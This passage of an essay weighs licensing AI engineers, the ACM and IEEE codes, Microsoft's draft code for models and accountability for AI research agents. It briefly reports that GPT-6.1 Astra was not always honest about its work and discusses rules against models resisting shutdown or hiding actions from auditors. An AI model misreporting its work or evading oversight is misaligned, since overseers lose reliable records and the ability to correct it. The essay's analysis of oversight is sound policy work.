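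The licence is also supposed to protect people who refuse to do dangerous work. If the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Sharma argues, Meta couldn't force its engineers to release one, just as a hospital can't order a doctor to see so many patients that their care suffers. Licensing would also make it harder to give refused work to other contractors, which is what happened with Google's drone project, because the same rule would bind them. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance too, so managers would have a financial reason not to ask for dangerous work. Managers could still find another pretext to fire an engineer who refused, so engineers would also need protection in employment law.

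### Objections to a licence

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he could see the appeal of licensing but that it had "never seemed feasible". Readers of his blog gave many of the reasons.

Several of them expected a closed profession that would limit its membership and raise prices. Sharma admits that some professions behave this way. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She would rely on lay board members and antitrust law to prevent this, and notes that the Supreme Court opened state licensing boards to antitrust claims in 2015.

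A shortage of engineers might reduce the danger to outsiders. If it left five frontier developers instead of ten, each with a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply would rise from 60% to 77%. Sharma, by contrast, hopes that a portable licence will help engineers leave the big companies and start their own. That would be good for competition, but having more developers would lower the chance that all of them comply.

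Leniency is a more worrying kind of protectionism. Sharma reports that the public often sees professional discipline as slow, secretive and soft, and that state medical boards lack the money to monitor doctors properly. She proposes funding the AI board well and suggests that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could handle enforcement.

It is also unclear who would need a licence. One of Schneier's readers, a signal-processing engineer, wondered whether a simple filter for controlling a motor might count as AI. Sharma would let the board decide, so that the definition could change with the technology. The precedent in software engineering is discouraging. The organisation that writes licensing exams for American engineers introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

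A narrower licence looks more practical. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls, not everyone who works at the plant. An AI board could likewise license only the people who authorise a training run above a certain size or the release of the resulting model, since they are few and make the most important decisions.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that companies control the researchers. Another of Schneier's readers noted that the Hippocratic Oath was not meant for corporate employees. A family doctor with her own practice can refuse a patient's request and lose only that patient. Frontier AI researchers mostly work for a handful of companies and often hold shares in them. Any standards board would have to rely on these researchers for much of its expertise.

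Malpractice law could make this worse. Courts usually judge professionals by what competent members of the profession customarily do. Sharma says this would protect careful engineers, but it would also protect careless ones if carelessness were the custom. If every leading developer released its models after two weeks of testing, an engineer who did the same could defend it as normal practice. People whose pay doesn't depend on the next release would have to set the standards before courts began applying malpractice law.

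An American licensing board couldn't discipline an engineer in Hangzhou or stop anyone from downloading a foreign model. It could reach foreign companies only if a law required a licensed engineer's signature on any model sold in the United States.

### What the ACM and IEEE can do

Computing already has professional codes, but they are not backed by a licence. The ACM's current code, from 2018, calls for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, it needs frequent reassessment "or it should not be deployed". Under the code, members must report signs of danger and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. IEEE, a much larger society for electrical engineering and related fields, requires its members to promise to hold public safety "paramount" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public.

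Both codes therefore protect outsiders more directly than the Declaration of Helsinki does. But they are short and general, and Sharma calls the ACM's standards "threadbare" compared with medical guidelines. A developer that frequently tests its models could claim to satisfy the ACM's sentence on deployment even if the models performed badly in those tests.

The ACM and IEEE can both expel members who break their codes. IEEE can also suspend or censure them, and the ACM can bar offenders from its conferences and journals. An expelled member might be embarrassed but could keep working. People who never joined have nothing to lose, and AI employers rarely ask about membership. The ACM also passed up a chance to strengthen its code in 1999, when it opposed licensing software engineers on the grounds that the field wasn't mature enough.

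The societies can still help a member who speaks up. In 1972 BART, the new rapid transit system around San Francisco, fired three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. That October a train ran off the end of the line at Fremont and injured several people. When the engineers sued, IEEE submitted a brief arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes a duty to protect the public. The engineers settled for $75,000 before any court ruled on that argument. IEEE later gave them an award, but they did not get their jobs back.

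A society that went further might violate competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ethical rule against competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap work would endanger the public. A code that required AI researchers to slow down could also be struck down. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that AI executives have suggested a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent for this reason.

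### Codes for models

Some of the most detailed codes in AI are for the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long descriptions of how their models should behave, and in September 2026 Microsoft sought public comment on a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

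Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, lists the main clauses of Microsoft's code. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. When it works by itself, it must stop at an agreed point and get new permission to continue. If it can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the task. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, adds that models may not help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out offensive cyber operations.

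Some of these clauses are more precise than anything in the ACM's code, and a tester could check them. But the draft applies only to Microsoft's own MAI models, not to the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and planned a revised version for the end of 2026 to guide models from 2027 onwards. It described the code as a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models perform now.

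A code that describes how a finished model should act can't replace one for researchers, because people decide whether to train a more dangerous model, how long to test it and when to release it. A model also has no licence or salary to lose, so when it breaks its code, its developer has to notice the fault and retrain it.

A good professional code also helps people defy an employer who wants something dangerous. By contrast, Microsoft's draft code for AI lets a model refuse a harmful task but never resist being stopped, because nobody can yet be confident that a model defying its developers would have good reasons.

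### When AI systems do the research

Codes of research ethics assume that researchers are people. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes "AI scientists" that form hypotheses, then plan and run experiments with minimal human supervision. Tomašev and colleagues expect these systems to pass tasks to one another and to people, sometimes across several institutions. Human science relies on trust, peer review and reputation, which may be too slow for such arrangements, so the researchers want new infrastructure that can, among other things, track accountability and liability.

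Being struck off a register wouldn't matter to an AI agent, so a code has to bind a person. Sharma's rule about the engineer's seal suggests that whoever authorises the research should answer for all of it, including the parts no human looked at. The risk of losing a licence would give a supervisor who can't keep track of fifty agents a good reason to run ten instead, even if it seems harsh to hold someone responsible for more work than they can read.

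Codes for models could make this fairer. If an agent has to stop at an agreed point and ask before continuing, it can record who gave each permission and what they knew. But that record is reliable only if the agent is honest, and GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about its work, so an auditor would need logs that the agent can't edit.

Automation also weakens researchers' power to refuse, which codes depend on. OpenAI's staff could bring back a chief executive in 2023 because the company could hardly run without them. A company whose AI systems do most of the research needs fewer people to cooperate, so a refusal disrupts it less. Fewer people will make the remaining human decisions, which at least makes it easier to say whom a code should bind.

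### Clauses for an AI declaration

Someone outside the company would have to check that it meets each duty in an AI declaration, and independent review is probably the hardest duty to arrange. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called on developers to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. But Suleyman told Herrera that AI companies had discussed such evaluators for years and still had to find a neutral party, define the work, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

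Registration is further along. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 computing operations in training. This rule is weaker than the one the medical editors set in 2005, because the notice doesn't go to a public registry and may arrive after training has begun.

The table lists clauses such a declaration might contain. Some of the penalties are already law in at least one jurisdiction, and the others would need new legislation.

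| Duty | Who could check it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the plan for a very large training run to independent review before it starts | Evaluators with employee-level access who report to a regulator | A ban on selling the model (new law) |
| Set limits in advance and stop if tests show that the model has passed them | An outside auditor who compares the results with the written limits | In New York from 2027, civil penalties for large developers that breach their own frameworks |
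| Register the run before it begins | A regulator with access to cloud providers' records | In the European Union, fines for failing to notify the Commission; elsewhere, conferences could refuse related papers |
| Report serious incidents and failed safety tests | Staff, and organisations that suffered an attack | Civil penalties in California for unreported critical incidents; a penalty for hiding failed tests in general (new law) |
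| Name one person who approves each training run and each release | The company's directors and a licensing board | Loss of that person's licence (new law) |
| Record what AI agents did and who authorised it | An auditor with logs that the agents can't edit | The person who gave permission answers for any harm (new law) |
| Let staff refuse or report dangerous work without reprisal | Courts and employment regulators | Damages for the employee, which some AI workers in California can already seek for retaliation against whistleblowers |
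| Compensate outsiders who suffer harm | Courts | Damages, backed by compulsory insurance (new law) |
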